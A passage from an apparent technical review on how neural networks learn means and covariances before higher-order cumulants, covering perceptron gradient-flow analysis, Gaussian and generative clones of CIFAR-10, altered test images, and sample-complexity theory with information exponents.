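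As an example, let the class means be $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and let $x_1$ have variance 4 and $x_2$ variance 1 in each class, with no correlation between them. The means are equally far apart in both inputs, but $x_1$ is noisier. The mean-difference classifier ignores this and uses the sum $x_1 + x_2$. In the positive class this sum has mean 2 and variance 5. If the inputs are Gaussian, it falls below zero, and the classifier is wrong, with probability

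$$\Phi\left(-\frac{2}{\sqrt{5}}\right) \approx 18.6\%,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. Fisher's discriminant divides each mean by the variance, which gives the weights $(1/4, 1)$. The weighted sum now has mean 1.25 and variance 1.25, and the error falls to $\Phi(-\sqrt{1.25}) \approx 13.2\%$.

The first-order equation also shows how the weights turn from one direction to the other. If both weights start at zero, they first grow equally, because only the mean term acts when $w = 0$. The covariance term is proportional to the weights, so it takes effect as they grow. The ratio of the first weight to the second falls from 1 to 0.52 at $t = 0.5\,\tau$, to 0.35 at $t = \tau$ and to 0.27 at $t = 2\,\tau$, and ends at Fisher's value of 0.25.

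### The first correction that is not Gaussian

Order two brings in third moments, but in this dataset they contain nothing new. To see why, write each input as $x = y\mu + e$, where $e$ is the deviation from the class mean, and let $a = \mu \cdot w$ and $v = w^T \Sigma w$. A rectangle is symmetric about its centre, so the third cumulants of $e$ are zero, and

$$\mathbb{E}[y\lambda^2 x] = (a^2 + v)\,\mu + 2a\,\Sigma w.$$

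The right-hand side is a combination of the same two vectors, $\mu$ and $\Sigma w$, that appear at order one. If the flow stops, it must do so where $\Sigma w$ is a multiple of $\mu$, so $w$ is again Fisher's discriminant.

Order three brings in fourth moments. Let $\kappa_{ijkl}$ be the fourth cumulants within each class, and define the vector $K(w)$ with entries $K_i(w) = \sum_{jkl} \kappa_{ijkl}\, w_j w_k w_l$. Then

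$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3 x] = (a^3 + 3av)\,\mu + 3(a^2 + v)\,\Sigma w + K(w).$$

Only $K(w)$ can point in a new direction. Collecting the terms gives the condition for a stationary point,

$$c_1\,\mu = c_2\,\Sigma w + c_3\,K(w),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the weights through $a$ and $v$, and $c_3 = \gamma_3$. For Gaussian classes $K(w)$ is zero and Fisher's discriminant remains the answer, however many orders one includes. For other classes, Refinetti and colleagues treated $c_3$ as a small number and looked for a solution close to the discriminant $w^{(1)} = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The correction to it is $c_3$ times a vector in the direction

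$$w^{(2)} \propto -\Sigma^{-1} K(w^{(1)}).$$

Batterman and Woodward compare this procedure to calculations in quantum field theory, where physicists start from a Gaussian field and add non-Gaussian corrections one order at a time.

Rectangles with variances 4 and 1 would overlap, so this example uses smaller ones, each 6 wide and 2 high, with the centres still at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The positive class has $x_1$ between −2 and 4 and $x_2$ between 0 and 2, and the negative class is its reflection through the origin. The two rectangles touch along the line $x_2 = 0$. A uniform variable of width $L$ has variance $L^2/12$, so the variances are 3 and 1/3, and Fisher's discriminant has weights proportional to $(1, 9)$.

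| Classifier | Direction of the weights | Error on the rectangles | Error on Gaussian classes with the same means and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 1) | 16.7% | 13.7% |
| Fisher's discriminant | (1, 9) | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| Perfect for the rectangles | (0, 1) | 0% | 4.2% |

Fisher's discriminant is the best choice for the Gaussian classes, but it still gives too much weight to $x_1$ for the rectangles. The rectangles differ from the Gaussian classes only in their higher cumulants. A uniform variable of width $L$ has fourth cumulant $-L^4/120$, which is −10.8 for $x_1$ and about −0.13 for $x_2$. These values give a correction in the direction $(1, 81)$, which is within one degree of the perfect direction $(0, 1)$.

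The choice of fourth-order statistic matters. Refinetti and colleagues also computed the correction with three plausible alternatives to the within-class cumulant, and none of them pointed towards the perfect classifier. The same happens in the 6-by-2 example:

| Statistic used in place of $\kappa_{ijkl}$ | Direction of the correction |
|---|---|
| Fourth cumulant within each class (correct) | (1, 81) |
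| Fourth moment within each class | −(1, 6) |
| Fourth moment of the pooled data | −(1, 8.7) |
| Fourth cumulant of the pooled data | (1, 9.4) |

The two moments give corrections roughly opposite to Fisher's discriminant because even a Gaussian variable has a large fourth moment, which comes from its covariance. Using the fourth moment would therefore change the discriminant for Gaussian classes too, although the discriminant is already optimal for them.

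The pooled cumulant fails for a different reason. In the pooled data, the label sets the mean to $+\mu$ or $-\mu$ with equal probability. This random sign has a fourth cumulant of −2, so the pooled cumulant is $\kappa_{ijkl} - 2\mu_i\mu_j\mu_k\mu_l$, where the first term is the within-class cumulant. The second term contributes a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ to the correction, which is Fisher's discriminant again, and in the example it is much larger than the first. A network could therefore learn the fourth cumulant of the pooled inputs and still lack the part that helps it classify.

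### Training the same neuron on Gaussian clones

Refinetti and colleagues checked this account by building two clones of the rectangular dataset. One was a mixture of two isotropic Gaussians with the correct means but the same variance in every direction, for which the best classifier is the mean difference. The other was a mixture of two Gaussians with the correct means and covariances, for which the best classifier is Fisher's discriminant. They trained the perceptron on the rectangles and on each clone, starting from the same initial weights, and tested all three versions on the rectangles.

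At first the three versions had the same accuracy, so the perceptron was using only the class means. The version trained on full Gaussians matched the one trained on rectangles until a time of about 50, in the units of the paper's plot. It then levelled off at the accuracy of Fisher's discriminant, while the version trained on rectangles reached zero test error. These results are stronger evidence for the order of learning than the truncated equations, because they don't depend on expanding the activation function.

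The perceptron's boundary is a straight line throughout training. Refinetti and colleagues stress that the perceptron therefore finds a better line by using more statistics, but does not learn a more complex function. Their conjecture differs from the claim by Nakkiran and colleagues that SGD makes the learned classifier itself more complex. Nakkiran and colleagues had left open which measure of complexity grows. For the perceptron, any measure that depends only on the boundary's shape stays constant, even though the boundary's position comes to depend on higher-order statistics.

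The same experiment shows a limit of Gaussian equivalence, the principle that matching means and covariances are enough to predict a network's error. Refinetti and colleagues solved equations from earlier work on Gaussian mixtures to predict the perceptron's test error over time. The prediction was accurate throughout for a perceptron trained and tested on the Gaussian mixture, but accurate only until a time of about 10 for one trained and tested on the rectangles.

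The failure at 10 comes well before the separation at 50, but the two times come from different comparisons. The separation is between two perceptrons tested on the same data, so it shows when the difference in their training data begins to matter. The failure at 10 is a gap between errors on two different test sets, and the table of errors shows that even identical weights can have different error rates on rectangles and on matching Gaussians. This gap is probably small at the start of training because random weights mix the two rectangular inputs with $D-2$ Gaussian ones, which makes $\lambda$ nearly Gaussian. It grows as the weights concentrate on $x_1$ and $x_2$.

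Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, prove that a similar distinction holds for linear classifiers at the end of training, when the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion. Their inputs are combinations of independent factors, a few of which are informative, meaning that their means differ between the two classes. If the informative factors are Gaussian within each class, Gaussian equivalence holds for both training and test error, whatever the distribution of the other factors. If the informative factors are not Gaussian, as with $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the rectangles, the equivalence can fail.

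The square loss $(y - \lambda)^2/2$, with no activation function, is a special case. Mai and Liao find that training on the real data and on its Gaussian counterpart then produces classifiers with the same error on any given test set, though that error can still depend on whether the test set is Gaussian. The perceptron's equations are consistent with this result. When $\sigma(\lambda) = \lambda$, the gradient flow ends at order one and the weights settle at Fisher's discriminant. The higher cumulants of the rectangles affect the weights only because the activation function is curved. Mai and Liao's theorem does not cover the curved case, because it requires a convex loss and $(\sigma(\lambda) - y)^2$ is not convex in $\lambda$ for an S-shaped $\sigma$.

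### Where the derivation is weak

Cutting off the series after one, two or four terms gives a list of directions, each better than the last, but does not by itself show that the perceptron's weights pass through them in that order. The order in time comes from the power of the weights in each term. If the weights start small, the mean term has its full size from the start, while the covariance term grows in proportion to the weights and the fourth-cumulant term grows with their cube.

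But the initial weights in the simulations were not small enough to keep the pre-activation $\lambda$ near zero, where the linear and cubic approximations to $\tanh$ are accurate. With weights and inputs of variance 1, $\lambda$ also has a variance of about 1. At $\lambda = 1$, $\tanh$ is 0.76, while the linear approximation gives 1 and the cubic one gives 0.67. The series for $\tanh$ doesn't converge when $|\lambda| > \pi/2$, a range that contains about 12% of standard Gaussian values.

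An expansion in cumulants avoids this problem. Let $z = yx$, which has mean $\mu$ in both classes, and let $G(\lambda) = (1 - \sigma(\lambda))\,\sigma'(\lambda)$. For an activation such as $\tanh$, the gradient flow is then

$$\tau \frac{dw}{dt} = \mathbb{E}[G(w \cdot z)\,z] = \mathbb{E}[G]\,\mu + \mathbb{E}[G']\,\Sigma w + \frac{1}{6}\,\mathbb{E}[G''']\,K(w) + \cdots,$$

where the remaining terms contain the sixth and higher cumulants. The coefficients are now averages over the actual pre-activations, so $\lambda$ may be large. What has to be small is each individual weight on $x_1$ and $x_2$. After the rescaling by $1/\sqrt{D}$, random initial weights have a size of about $1/\sqrt{D}$. In the plane of the rectangles, the three terms are then of order $1$, $D^{-1/2}$ and $D^{-3/2}$, up to constants. With 100 inputs, that is 1, 0.1 and 0.001. The means come first because the initial weights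 are spread over many inputs, much as in the one-neuron model of Ingrosso and Goldt.

The same formula is relevant to a gap in the third-order argument. Refinetti and colleagues plot the direction $w^{(2)}$ but do not state the sign of $c_3$, which helps determine whether the weights turn towards $w^{(2)}$ or away from it. For an S-shaped activation that is symmetric about zero, $\gamma_3 = 4\beta_1\beta_3$ is negative ($-4/3$ for $\tanh$). When the pre-activations are small, $c_2$ is positive, and the weights should then turn away from the perfect classifier.

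Larger pre-activations reverse the effect. For $\tanh$, $G'''$ is 8 at $\lambda = 0$, which reproduces the coefficient $4/3$ of the cubic expansion. $G'''$ changes sign at a pre-activation of about 0.63 on the correct side of the boundary and stays negative beyond it. Once enough examples are past this point, the average $\mathbb{E}[G''']$ is negative. The fourth cumulants of the rectangles are also negative, so their term now favours the perfect classifier. This calculation stops at the fourth cumulant, but it fits the simulations, in which the perceptron reaches zero error. It also suggests that the last stage depends on the neuron being close to saturation, where an expansion around $\lambda = 0$ is least reliable.

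The rectangular dataset is also too symmetric to test every order. Biderman and colleagues count co-skewness, a third-order statistic, among the cumulants that Refinetti and colleagues showed networks learn late. But every third cumulant of the rectangular data is zero, so the derivation goes directly from the second order to the fourth. It doesn't show whether a network would use a third cumulant before a fourth if the data had both.

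Refinetti and colleagues say that the derivation does not readily extend even to two-layer networks, but they give a general reason to expect similar behavior in larger networks. Any smooth model is approximately linear in its weights near their initial values, and quadratic and then higher-order terms become important as the weights move away. In the perceptron, this rising degree makes the model sensitive first to means and then to covariances. However, the approximation breaks down early in networks whose hidden units change substantially during training. For these networks, they relied on the other half of their method, training on clones and testing on the real data, which does not require solving the equations.

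## Image classifiers tested with artificial copies of their data, 2022 to 2024

A clone is an artificial dataset that matches chosen statistics of a real one. Refinetti and colleagues trained deep networks on clones and tested them on real photographs. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues instead trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones. In both experiments, networks depended mainly on means and covariances early in training and on higher-order statistics later. The two methods have different weaknesses, so together they support this result better than either alone.

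### Four clones of CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images in ten classes. Refinetti and colleagues built two clones from Gaussians and took two more from generative neural networks.

The Gaussian clones are built the same way as those of the rectangular dataset. The simpler one has one isotropic Gaussian per class, so each image is the average image of its class with independent noise added to each pixel. The other is a Gaussian mixture fitted to the mean and covariance of each class.

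The Gaussian mixture is less exact than described above. Refinetti and colleagues sampled each colour channel from its own mixture. If they drew the three channels independently, as this implies, the clone has the right covariances within each channel but lacks those between channels, which make up two thirds of the 4.7 million distinct variances and covariances. They also clipped pixel values to the range 0 to 255, which shifts the means and covariances slightly and adds some higher cumulants. The random crops and mirror flips used in training add a few more, because a mixture of shifted and mirrored Gaussians is not Gaussian. The missing covariances probably make the clone a poorer substitute for photographs, so the experiment may understate how long into training means and covariances are enough.

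Since Marcinkiewicz's theorem rules out a clone that stops at the third order, Refinetti and colleagues made the next one with generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN pairs a generator, which turns random numbers into images, with a second network that learns to distinguish those images from real ones. They trained one GAN on each class. With the original training algorithm, the images looked good but had the wrong covariance and sometimes the wrong mean. This would have spoiled the comparison, because the clone would have differed from the photographs at low orders as well as high ones. With a variant called the Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, the means and covariances of the images converged towards the real ones.

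The most realistic clone is cifar5m, a dataset that Nakkiran and others published in 2021. Its images come from a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. A separate classifier labeled the images. It had been trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and then on CIFAR-10.

Refinetti and colleagues checked the WGAN images with a network that classifies 94% of real CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It classified 80% of the WGAN images correctly. The available figure for cifar5m is not comparable because it comes from the opposite test. A network trained on cifar5m classifies 89% of real images correctly, compared with 95% for the same type of network trained on real images. Refinetti and colleagues also trained the same network on each clone, and the one trained on cifar5m was more accurate on real images by the end of training,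 which supports their ranking of the two.

### How long each clone can replace the photographs

The main experiment used ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers and shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block. Refinetti and colleagues trained it on the photographs and on each clone, starting from the same initial weights each time, and tested every trained network on real CIFAR-10 images. The table shows how long each network trained on a clone matched the accuracy of the one trained on photographs. The last two columns are calculated using the batch size of 128.

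| Training images | Matching accuracy for about | Images processed | Passes over 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 50 steps | 6,400 | 0.13 |
| WGAN | 1,000 steps | 128,000 | 2.6 |
| cifar5m | 2,000 steps | 256,000 | 5.1 |

For the first 50 steps, the higher cumulants of the photographs made no visible difference to accuracy. The full 200 passes take about 78,000 steps, so even the cifar5m version fell behind within the first 3% of training. Refinetti and colleagues write elsewhere that its accuracy agrees with the original for almost the entire training. That can be true only if training is measured by the rise in accuracy, most of which may happen early, rather than by the number of steps.

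They found the same ordering in four other networks:

- a fully connected network with 512 hidden units, trained on greyscale images
- LeNet, a five-layer convolutional network from 1998
- DenseNet121, a much deeper convolutional network
- a vision transformer, which has no convolutions and instead divides the image into patches that exchange information

The vision transformer matters most here, because it shows that the ordering doesn't depend on convolutional filters.

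In the long run, the fully connected network classified photographs better after training on the Gaussian mixture than after training on WGAN images, although the WGAN images look far more like photographs. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that precise means and covariances matter more for such a network than the higher cumulants that the WGAN's convolutions produce. Even LeNet, which has only two convolutional layers, did better after training on the WGAN images.

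The generative clones do not isolate a single order of statistics, because WGAN and cifar5m images probably differ from photographs in every cumulant from the third up. The switch from the Gaussian mixture to the generative clones is evidence that networks use pairwise statistics before higher-order ones. The later separation of the WGAN and cifar5m curves shows only that a more realistic clone remains a good substitute for the photographs for longer, which would also happen if a network learned all the higher orders together.

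Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal predictions either, and Refinetti and colleagues recommend finer measures of generalisation for future work.

### Controls for other explanations

Refinetti and colleagues tested whether random initial weights cause the early Gaussian phase. Such weights make the pre-activations nearly Gaussian, which could make the network insensitive to higher cumulants at first. The team repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 pre-trained on ImageNet, whose initial weights were large and strongly correlated, and retrained all its layers. The clones fell behind in the same order, although the network learned much faster and reached a higher final accuracy than without pre-training.

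This control rules out random weights throughout the network as the cause. The last layer probably still started with random weights, because an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs and CIFAR-10 needs ten. The pre-trained features may already contain higher-order information while the new last layer still learns the simplest differences between classes first.

A single Gaussian per class may also be too crude. A class that contains several kinds of picture could be a mixture of several Gaussians, and the network might depart from the clone because it has begun to tell these kinds apart. To test this, Refinetti and colleagues merged the ten classes into two groups, one with cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses, and the other with planes, cars, birds, ships and trucks. Birds went with the vehicles because bird and ship pictures both tend to have blue backgrounds. They then trained LeNet on two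 clones, one with a single Gaussian for each group and the other with a separate Gaussian for each of the ten original classes.

Training on either clone matched the accuracy of training on photographs up to the same step. The more detailed mixture gave higher accuracy only later in training. A mixture of five Gaussians has non-zero higher cumulants because its components differ. Adding these cumulants did not make the match last longer, so the network must have been using some other higher-order information when it left the Gaussian phase.

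The third objection is that the ordering might follow from calculus alone, because a smooth model's expansion in its weights rises in degree. Refinetti and colleagues reply that a model of degree three should respond to every difference in the third cumulants. The WGAN and cifar5m images presumably have somewhat different third cumulants from the photographs and from each other. Their curves should therefore separate soon after the Gaussian mixture falls behind at about step 50, but they stay together until about step 1,000.

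Refinetti and colleagues propose that only part of a higher cumulant affects learning at this stage, for example a few directions in which it is large. This is plausible, but they assumed that the third cumulants differed and did not measure the difference. If both generators happen to reproduce the third cumulants well, the long agreement is not evidence against the objection.

### Which layers respond to higher-order statistics

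None of these experiments shows where in a network the higher-order statistics have their effect. Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) studied this in fully connected networks in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*. They calculated how each layer changes the cumulants of its inputs, but did not follow the order of learning over time.

A layer first computes $z = Wy + b$, where $y$ is the output of the previous layer, $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a list of constants. This step keeps the orders apart, since the mean of $z$ depends only on the mean of $y$ and the covariance of $z$ only on the covariance of $y$. The activation function then mixes them. For the quadratic activation $\phi(z) = z + \alpha z^2$ and a single pre-activation $z$ with mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ and cumulants $\kappa_3$ and $\kappa_4$,

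$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)] = \alpha\sigma^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\phi(z)] = \sigma^2 + 2\alpha\kappa_3 + \alpha^2(\kappa_4 + 2\sigma^4).$$

If two classes differ only in $\kappa_3$, one layer turns this into a difference in variance, and the next turns that into a difference in mean. The network can then separate the classes by the sign of an output.

With the squared error, the average loss depends only on the mean and covariance of the outputs in each class. Higher cumulants of the data can therefore affect training only if some layer converts them into means and covariances. Fischer and colleagues argue that the first layer does most of this conversion. For a hidden unit with $N$ inputs and weights of size about $1/\sqrt{N}$, the third cumulant of the pre-activation shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ and the fourth as $1/N$, if the inputs are only weakly dependent. Later layers in a wide network therefore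 pass on little beyond means and covariances.

One experiment used a "statistical model", which has the same weights as the network but passes only the mean and covariance of each class from layer to layer. The researchers trained the weights in this model, then put them into the real network and tested it on real images. On MNIST, ordinary training reached about 94% accuracy. Training the network on Gaussian clones of the digits lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and using the statistical model lowered it by another 0.9. Removing the higher cumulants from the data lowered accuracy more than ignoring them inside the network did.

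This difference likely arises because pixels depend strongly on one another, which violates the condition for the formula. The scaling with $N$ cannot explain it by itself. The images had 784 pixels and the hidden layers had 100 units, so the formula gives stronger suppression at the first layer than at later ones.

Fischer and colleagues also built a task in which both classes have the same mean and covariance but opposite third cumulants. The trained network classified about 96% of examples correctly. The statistical model with only means and covariances did no better than chance, but including the third cumulants in its first layer brought its accuracy close to the network's.

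On CIFAR-10, the statistical model reached 37.6% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for ordinary training. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates of the means and covariances were more accurate because they came from all 50,000 images, while ordinary training used batches of 100. They conclude that fully connected networks use mainly Gaussian statistics when the input dimension is high. But these networks had at most 200 units per layer and performed poorly, so the result may not hold for larger ones. It does agree with the better performance of Refinetti and colleagues' fully connected network after training on Gaussian images.

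In the ResNet18 of Refinetti and colleagues, a convolutional network, each first-layer filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so it has only 27 inputs. By the argument of Fischer and colleagues, averaging over 27 strongly dependent inputs should suppress the higher cumulants much less than averaging over the 3,072 in a whole image. This may be one reason why convolutional networks move beyond the Gaussian phase so soon.

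### Testing with altered images

Belrose and colleagues changed the test images to measure which statistics a network trained on photographs responds to. Training on a clone doesn't show this directly, because it tests how well a network can do without certain statistics.

They motivate the experiment by expanding the loss $L(x)$ around the mean input $\mu$. Averaging over the test data gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}\, C_{ij} + \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i,j,k} \frac{\partial^3 L}{\partial x_i \partial x_j \partial x_k}\, \kappa_{ijk} + \cdots,$$

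where the derivatives are at $\mu$. There is no first-order term because the average deviation from the mean is zero. If the first few terms account for nearly all of the loss, then changing the higher-order statistics of the images can hardly affect it.

The expansion also suggests that networks learn low-order statistics before higher-order ones. The term of order $n$ contains the factor $1/n!$, and for pixel values between 0 and 1 the moments also shrink as the order rises, so the low-order terms should dominate at the start of training. As the network learns, its derivatives become correlated with the moments of the data, and Belrose and colleagues expect the second-order term to become important first, then the third, and so on.

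Belrose and colleagues present this argument as an intuition, and it has gaps. It assumes that the higher derivatives of an untrained network are not too large. But many networks use the activation function ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and equal to its input for positive ones, so it has no second derivative at the kink at zero. Belrose and colleagues point out that smooth functions can approximate ReLU as closely as one likes. However, the closer the approximation, the larger its higher derivatives near the kink. The case for the ordering therefore rests on the experiments.

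They argue that a network that uses only statistics up to order $k$ should meet two criteria. It should classify images of class A as B when their first $k$ orders of statistics are replaced with those of class B. It should also remain as accurate when the information in the higher orders is removed.

Belrose and colleagues tested both criteria on two modern architectures, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and the transformer Swin V2, each in five sizes. Training lasted 65,536 steps in batches of 128 images. They also trained a third network, RegNet-Y, with a different optimiser and learning-rate schedule to check that these did not determine the result. The datasets were CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a new dataset, CIFARNet, with 200,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. They assembled CIFARNet from ImageNet pictures, choosing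 ten classes close to those of CIFAR-10.

### Grafting one class's statistics onto another

To make images of class $P$ match the mean and covariance of class $Q$, Belrose and colleagues used optimal transport, a theory of how to turn one distribution into another while moving the examples as little as possible. If the classes have means $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$, the map is

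$$T(x) = A(x - \mu_P) + \mu_Q, \qquad A = \Sigma_P^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\,\Sigma_Q\,\Sigma_P^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_P^{-1/2}.$$

Here $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix with non-negative eigenvalues whose square is $\Sigma$. Multiplying out $A\,\Sigma_P\,A$ gives $\Sigma_Q$, so the transformed images have the required covariance. This works whether or not the images are Gaussian. Among all maps that produce the target mean and covariance, this one changes the images least, as measured by the average squared change.

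For example, suppose that an image has two pixels, each with variance 1, and that their covariance is 0.6 in class $P$ and −0.6 in class $Q$. In class $P$ the variance is 1.6 along the direction in which the pixels rise together and 0.4 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. In class $Q$ these values are swapped. The map therefore halves each image's deviation from the mean along the first direction and doubles it along the second. In the original pixels,

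$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The map is linear apart from the shift in the mean, so it preserves much of the original picture's higher-order structure in distorted form. An edited image therefore contains conflicting evidence about its class, because it has the mean and covariance of the target class but retains some shapes from the source class.

Belrose and colleagues also used two milder edits. One shifts only the means and keeps pixel values in their allowed range. The other gives each pixel the distribution of values it has in the target class, but leaves the relations between pixels largely intact. When they applied the second edit to a picture of a Pekinese, with goldfish as the target class, the grass became a slightly darker green and the fur reddish, but the picture still clearly showed a dog.

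Each network's score was how often it chose the target class. With ten classes, random guessing would score 10%, and a network unaffected by the edits would score far lower because it would keep choosing the source class. On CIFAR-10, all the networks scored well above 10% at some point during training. ConvNeXt reached more than 40% near step 1,024 on images with both the mean and the covariance of the target class. When the single-pixel distributions were edited, the score peaked near step 512.

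These step counts are not comparable with the 50 steps of the Gaussian phase in ResNet18, because ConvNeXt was trained with a different optimiser, whose learning rate was still rising during the first 2,000 steps. The counts also mark different events, since higher-order statistics in the training data began to improve accuracy at step 50, while the effect of the grafted statistics peaked at step 1,024.

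Later in training the score fell, often to below 10%. By then the networks were classifying images mostly by the remaining structure of the source image, despite its altered mean and covariance. Model size had little effect on any of these curves.

### Deleting the higher orders

For their second criterion, Belrose and colleagues generated images that match the low-order statistics of each class and contain as little other information as possible. Among the distributions with those statistics, they looked for the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random draw is. If only the mean and covariance are fixed and pixels may take any value, this distribution is Gaussian.

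Real pixel values have a lower and an upper limit, and a network might quickly learn to depend on those limits. Belrose and colleagues therefore made a second version that stays within them. They knew of no formula for this distribution, so they started with a set of artificial images and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the statistics matched, while keeping the images as varied as possible. They also made two sets of images with independent pixels, which match the class means but not the correlations.

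Accuracy peaked earlier, and at a lower value, on images with independent pixels than on Gaussian images. It peaked latest on images with matched covariances and limited pixel values. The distributional simplicity bias predicts this order.

On some datasets, certain networks early in training classified the independent-pixel images more accurately than real ones. One likely reason is that independent noise largely cancels when a network adds up many pixels. In a photograph, brightness varies together over large areas, so the variation doesn't cancel and a difference between class means is harder to detect. A network's high accuracy on the independent-pixel images therefore doesn't show that class means contribute as much to its accuracy on photographs.

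Results differed considerably between datasets. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, accuracy on the artificial images hardly fell later in training. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to the images' realism, since means and covariances alone can produce recognisable digits. Artificial CIFAR-10 images, by contrast, look nothing like their classes. On SVHN, no network ever did better than chance on images that matched only first-order statistics, perhaps because house numbers vary so much in colour, font and background.

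Results on CIFARNet resembled those on CIFAR-10, but with lower peaks on images that matched the covariances. Belrose and colleagues suggest that networks may start using higher-order statistics sooner when images have more pixels. Fischer and colleagues expect the opposite for fully connected networks. Both could be right if the difference is due to architecture, since a convolutional filter has the same number of inputs regardless of image size.

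Belrose and colleagues also tried to generate images that match the third-order statistics, but the images never came close enough to the target. For CIFAR-10 they adjusted 1,000 images, or about 3 million pixel values, to match about 4.8 billion distinct third-order statistics. A set of 1,000 images cannot exactly match even a full-rank covariance matrix, because its own covariance matrix has at most 999 non-zero eigenvalues out of 3,072. Accuracy was higher on the third-order images than on the second-order ones in 10 of the 15 combinations of network and dataset, but Belrose and colleagues place little weight on this. Their image experiments, like those with clones as training data, therefore test whether networks learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones, but not the order in which they learn the higher-order ones.

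### Why accuracy falls late in training

The late fall in accuracy on Gaussian images has two possible explanations. The network may have come to depend on higher-order statistics that these images lack, or it may respond unpredictably to the images because they are unlike anything in its training data. Accuracy fell least on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, where the artificial images are most realistic, but both explanations predict this, so comparing the datasets does not show which is correct.

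The grafted images are better evidence because they still contain much of the original picture and the networks increasingly assigned them its class. But editing can also produce combinations of colours and textures that never occur in photographs.

Neither test shows that a trained network stops using means and covariances. A network could still use them to classify photographs but fail on images that reproduce only those statistics. Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks keep what they share with a linear classifier as they learn more.

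Refinetti and colleagues avoided the problem of unfamiliar test images by always testing on photographs. Their unfamiliar images are in the training set instead, and a network may learn something from them that it would never learn from photographs. Because the methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is fairly strong evidence that image classifiers use pairwise statistics before higher-order ones, at least on small images with ten classes.

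Extending either method to ImageNet is difficult. Refinetti and colleagues left it for later because they would have needed a separate generative model for each of the 1,000 classes. The transport map of Belrose and colleagues requires memory that grows with the fourth power of the image's width and computation that grows with the sixth. Going from 64 pixels to 224, a common width for ImageNet classifiers, would take about 150 times the memory and 1,800 times the computation for each pair of classes.

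## How many samples higher-order statistics cost, and what makes them cheaper, 2021 to 2025

The ResNet18 that Refinetti and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 began to benefit from higher-order statistics after about 6,400 images. In theory, a single neuron trained with online SGD needs about $d^3$ examples to find a direction in input space that shows up only in the fourth and higher cumulants. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, that is 29 billion examples, more than four million times as many, though the theory describes a single neuron, not a ResNet18. Since 2020, researchers have established where the $d^3$ comes from and found one property of data that removes it.

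### The overlap with a hidden direction

Suppose the inputs look like standard Gaussian noise in every direction except one, called the spike. Let $v$ be the unit vector along the spike, and let $w$ be a neuron's weights, rescaled to length 1 after every step. A single number, the overlap $\alpha = w \cdot v$, then measures the neuron's progress. It is 1 when the weights point along the spike and 0 when they are perpendicular to it.

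Random starting weights have an overlap of size about $1/\sqrt{d}$, because the squares of the $d$ components of $w$ add up to 1 and no direction is favoured. For $d = 10{,}000$ this is 0.01. Weak recovery is the point at which the overlap reaches a size, such as 0.1, that does not shrink as $d$ grows. The steps before weak recovery are called the search phase.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) proved in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* that the length of the search phase depends mainly on the loss's information exponent $k$. They studied problems in which the average loss depends on the weights only through the overlap $\alpha$. The information exponent is the lowest power of $\alpha$, apart from the constant, that appears when this average loss is expanded in powers of $\alpha$. At an overlap of 0.01, $\alpha^2$ is 0.0001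 and $\alpha^4$ is 0.00000001, so a loss with a high information exponent is almost flat where training begins.

### From cumulants to powers of the overlap

Hermite polynomials show which power comes first. The first four are

$$h_1(s) = s, \quad h_2(s) = s^2 - 1, \quad h_3(s) = s^3 - 3s, \quad h_4(s) = s^4 - 6s^2 + 3.$$

Each Hermite polynomial is a power of $s$ minus the part that the lower polynomials already account for, much as a cumulant is a moment minus the part that lower orders predict. If $s$ is a standard Gaussian variable, the product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero. For any variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $h_3(s)$ is the third cumulant and that of $h_4(s)$ is the fourth.

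Their most useful property concerns two directions at once. If $x$ is standard Gaussian noise, then

$$\mathbb{E}[h_j(w \cdot x)\, h_k(v \cdot x)] = k!\,\alpha^k \ \text{ if } j = k, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Real inputs are not Gaussian noise, but one can still average over noise by weighting each point with the likelihood ratio $\ell(v \cdot x)$, the density of the data divided by the density of the noise. Expanding the neuron's activation function $\sigma$ and the ratio $\ell$ in Hermite polynomials gives

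$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\sigma(w \cdot x)] = \sum_{k \ge 0} \frac{a_k b_k}{k!}\,\alpha^k, \qquad a_k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}[\sigma(s)\,h_k(s)], \quad b_k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[h_k(v \cdot x)].$$

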